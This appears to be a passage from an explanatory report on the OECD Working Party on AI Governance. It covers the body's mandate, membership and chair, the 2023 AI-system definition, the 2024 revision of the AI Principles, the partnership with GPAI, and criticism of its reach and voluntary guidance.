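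The foresight work shows how delegates can direct experts. In 2023 the OECD created an Expert Group on AI Futures to consider possible milestones, benefits, risks and solutions. The Secretariat based its proposed vision for the group on feedback from the Working Party, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023). The *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) listed three planned outputs: a review of existing research and expert opinion, a report on AI and work, and a final report with policy recommendations.

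The Working Party also supports OECD standards on AI. It helped revise the AI Principles in 2023 and 2024, and the OECD published a memorandum explaining the new definition of an AI system. A related product is the voluntary reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in May 2023. Since February 2025, developers of advanced AI have been able to use the framework to publish comparable accounts of how they manage risks.

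The last task is outreach to countries outside the OECD. One example is the submission to the UN, which the Working Party considered at its seventh and eighth meetings, on 29 February and 26 March 2024. The Working Party held these eight meetings in about two years, roughly twice the Committee's normal pace.

A more substantial example is the AI Policy Toolkit, an online guide that helps governments find policies suited to their circumstances. The OECD scheduled the first release for 2 June 2026, according to its *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* reports that the OECD developed the toolkit through interviews and through workshops in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa.

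The mandate's emphasis has shifted slightly. In slides from December 2022, the OECD (2022) summarised the Working Party's subjects as national policies, sandboxes, jobs and skills, and foresight. The later summary does not list jobs and skills as a separate task, although they remain among the AI Principles' recommendations to governments. The OECD's employment directorate also monitors AI's effects on the labour market.

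The summary mentions no power to make binding rules, inspect companies or punish a government that ignores the Principles. The Working Party also cannot adopt a Recommendation, which only the Council can do. Its influence depends on governments and companies choosing to use what it produces.

### Who takes part

OECD governments nominate the delegates, who are mainly officials responsible for AI policy in their countries. Partner countries can nominate delegates too. The European Commission and the Committee's four stakeholder groups also take part.

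For countries outside the OECD, access depends on the Committee's participation plan. Participants have standing access, while Invitees can attend only when the Committee asks them. The 2023 plan listed 24 Invitees, nine of them African countries. India and Indonesia were Invitees because they had not accepted invitations from 2013 to become Participants. China was on the list because it had not accepted its invitation either. No country had the closer status of Associate, which requires adherence to the AI Principles, among other conditions.

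Five candidates for OECD membership (Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania) had separate rights. They could join all discussions except confidential sessions, but could not take part in decisions.

The Council suspended Russia with immediate effect on 8 March 2022, the same month the Committee created the Working Party, so Russia had almost no chance to take part in the new body.

A Bureau of elected members leads the Working Party and steers its work between meetings. GPAI's plan for joining forces with the OECD (GPAI, 2024) listed 14 Bureau members as of June 2024, none of them a partner country. Slovakia held the chair, and the other members were Canada, Colombia, the European Union, Germany, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Slovenia, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

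Juraj Čorba, a digital regulation expert at Slovakia's Ministry of Informatization, chaired the Working Party. According to his OECD speaker biography, he also led Slovakia's expert-level negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. It is unclear who chaired the Working Party before him or who has chaired it in 2026.

### A new definition of an AI system, 2023

In 2023 the OECD saw a "window of opportunity" to update the definition of an AI system in the AI Principles. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, had spread quickly since 2019. Several jurisdictions were also drafting AI laws, and the OECD wanted them to build on a common definition.

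The Committee approved the new definition on 16 October 2023 at a joint session with the Working Party, and the Council adopted it on 8 November.

| Element | 2019 definition | 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Defined by humans | Explicit or implicit |
| How the system works | Not described | Infers from input how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | The same, plus "content" |
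| Environment affected | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual |
| Variation between systems | Level of autonomy | Level of autonomy, and adaptiveness after deployment |

The change to objectives matters because developers do not always state a system's goal, and a model may learn from examples to behave as if it had one. Adding "content" clarified that the Principles cover generative AI, since a picture or an essay does not fit easily under predictions, recommendations or decisions. The reference to adaptiveness covers systems that keep changing after people start using them.

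The revision restored part of the 2018–19 expert group's account, but not the model that linked input to output. Leaving the model out keeps the definition open to different techniques, but readers need the OECD's explanatory memorandum to apply it to difficult cases.

### The Council names the Working Party, 2024

The Committee prepared its five-year report on the Principles through the Working Party. The report concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that it remained a useful reference for national policy, though parts needed updating. The bodies that made this assessment were also responsible for promoting the Principles.

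The ministers adopted a revised text at the Council's meeting on 3 May 2024. Many of the changes dealt with generative AI and with safety:

- AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression.
- Safeguards should cover intentional and unintentional misuse, as well as uses outside a system's intended purpose.
- Where appropriate, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.
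- AI actors should work with suppliers, users and others to manage risks throughout the lifecycle.
- Governments should make their AI rules work together across borders.

The new text also mentions environmental sustainability explicitly and adds the retirement of a system to the lifecycle. It replaces "capacity for human determination" with "human agency and oversight". The new phrase is somewhat closer to the unions' 2018 demand that humans remain in command, but the text still lists it only as an example of a safeguard.

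The most important change for the Working Party is in the instructions at the end. In 2019 the Council addressed them to the Committee alone, because the Working Party did not yet exist. The 2024 version instructs the Committee to act "through its Working Party on AI Governance". The Committee remains responsible, but the Working Party is now named in the legal instrument it was created to support. Replacing it with another body would probably require the Council to amend or reinterpret the text.

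The tasks are much the same as before. The 2019 text set a first deadline for progress on guidance, whereas under the 2024 text the Committee is to "develop and iterate" guidance as technology and priorities change. For reporting, the 2019 text required further reports "regularly" after the five-year report. The 2024 text requires the next report within five years of the revision, by May 2029, and later ones at least every ten years. Ten years is a long interval for AI, although the Committee can report sooner.

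### The agreement with GPAI

GPAI began with 15 founding members, including India, Singapore and the European Union. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Negotiations on a replacement failed, and GPAI's members extended the arrangement to 30 June 2024 while they looked for a lasting solution.

A working group narrowed the choice to either a secretariat outside the OECD or a new partnership with the OECD under GPAI's name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the partnership in March 2024 and approved a detailed plan on 26 June.

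Under the June plan, all OECD and GPAI members would belong to the new partnership "on an equal footing", whether or not they were in the OECD. Its main body would be a plenary that met at least twice a year and decided by consensus. The plenary would set the programme of work and budget, admit new members, and approve and declassify reports. Stakeholder groups could speak but not take part in decisions. A council of ministers would give high-level direction, and a steering group would prepare decisions between plenaries.

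The plan gave the Working Party's leaders a large part in the transition. Slovakia, which chaired the Working Party, was to co-chair the plenary with India for the rest of 2024. Its Bureau was to sit on the first steering group alongside the countries on GPAI's steering committee. The OECD's Network of Experts and GPAI's expert group were to merge into one community. The OECD's core budget would pay for most of the secretariat, while members that did not contribute to that budget would initially pay €20,000 a year, compared with €54,000 under the old arrangement.

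Much of this went ahead. The partners announced the agreement at a summit in New Delhi on 3–4 July 2024 and annexed the plan to the published declaration. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024) reports on a plenary in Paris on 12–13 November, apparently the first under the new arrangement. Čorba's biography confirms that the chair of the Working Party also became co-chair of GPAI. By 2026 the merged expert community had more than 500 members, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

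The link between the two chairs was temporary. Under the plan, Serbia and a country chosen by the plenary would take over in 2025. Digital Today reported that South Korea and Singapore are the co-chairs of GPAI for 2026. Singapore is not an OECD member, so its role shows that equal footing has had some effect.

### Two bodies with overlapping work

The Working Party continued to operate after the agreement. The June plan mentioned countries that would belong to both the Working Party and GPAI, and the Working Party was still overseeing the due diligence guidance in 2026. A comparison of the OECD's 2023 participation plan with GPAI's 2026 membership list shows that the two bodies' memberships differ considerably.

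| Countries | Status in the Working Party, 2023 plan | Status in GPAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The 38 OECD countries | Members | Members |
| Argentina, Brazil, Singapore | Participants | Members |
| Egypt, South Africa, Thailand | Participants | Not members |
| India, Saudi Arabia, Senegal | Invitees | Members |
| Malta, Serbia | Not listed | Members |
| China, Indonesia | Invitees | Not members |
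| Russia | Suspended | Not a member |

India has an equal vote in GPAI's consensus but needed an invitation to attend the Working Party under the 2023 plan. South Africa had regular access to the Working Party but no seat in GPAI.

The OECD has not published a clear division of labour between the Working Party and GPAI. GPAI's plenary approves its own programme of work and endorses policy reports. At a ministerial meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, GPAI listed projects including better tracking of national policies, data on computing capacity, the Hiroshima reporting framework, the AI Policy Toolkit and studies of AI agents (GPAI, 2026). Several of these fall within the Working Party's mandate on measurement, tools and outreach.

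The Working Party's clearest separate role is looking after the OECD's standards. The Council's instructions on the AI Principles are still carried out through it, and the foreword to the due diligence guidance cites those instructions. The two OECD committees approved that guidance, and the published approval does not mention GPAI's plenary. By contrast, the OECD released the policy toolkit under GPAI's name. GPAI seems to have taken over much of the wider programme, while the Working Party has kept the work that depends on OECD legal instruments.

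### Criticism and the OECD's replies

The UN advisory body's interim report said "all countries and regions" should take part in governing AI, a standard the Working Party does not meet. Even with GPAI's wider membership, Senegal is the only African country with an equal seat, and China has none. New members must adhere to the AI Principles, show that they play a proactive role in responsible AI, be able to nominate experts and pay the annual fee. Existing members then decide by consensus whether to admit them.

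In its reply to the UN, the OECD presented itself as a forum for expert analysis and shared practice that could complement the UN's work on human rights and capacity building. It said it was trying to bring more countries into its expert network, and offered to extend its policy database to UN members not yet included. The toolkit followed the same approach. Officials from Costa Rica and Niger were among the speakers at a session on it, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI*. These measures let more countries contribute and use the results, but do not give them a vote on OECD standards.

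Other criticism concerns the content of the Working Party's products. OECD Watch, a civil society network that lobbied for stronger due diligence guidance, had commented on the drafts, as had the business, labour and civil society groups. It was "disappointed" that the final text did not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment, but still considered the guidance useful because the guidance applies the OECD's risk-based approach to AI.

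The guidance is also voluntary, and its practical examples are not meant to be a complete checklist. The OECD argues that companies have good reasons to follow it anyway, because customers increasingly ask about AI risks before buying and a common approach makes it easier to operate under several countries' rules. This argument is reasonable for companies that sell to cautious customers or work across borders, but weaker where harm falls on people who are not customers and no national law requires a company to act.
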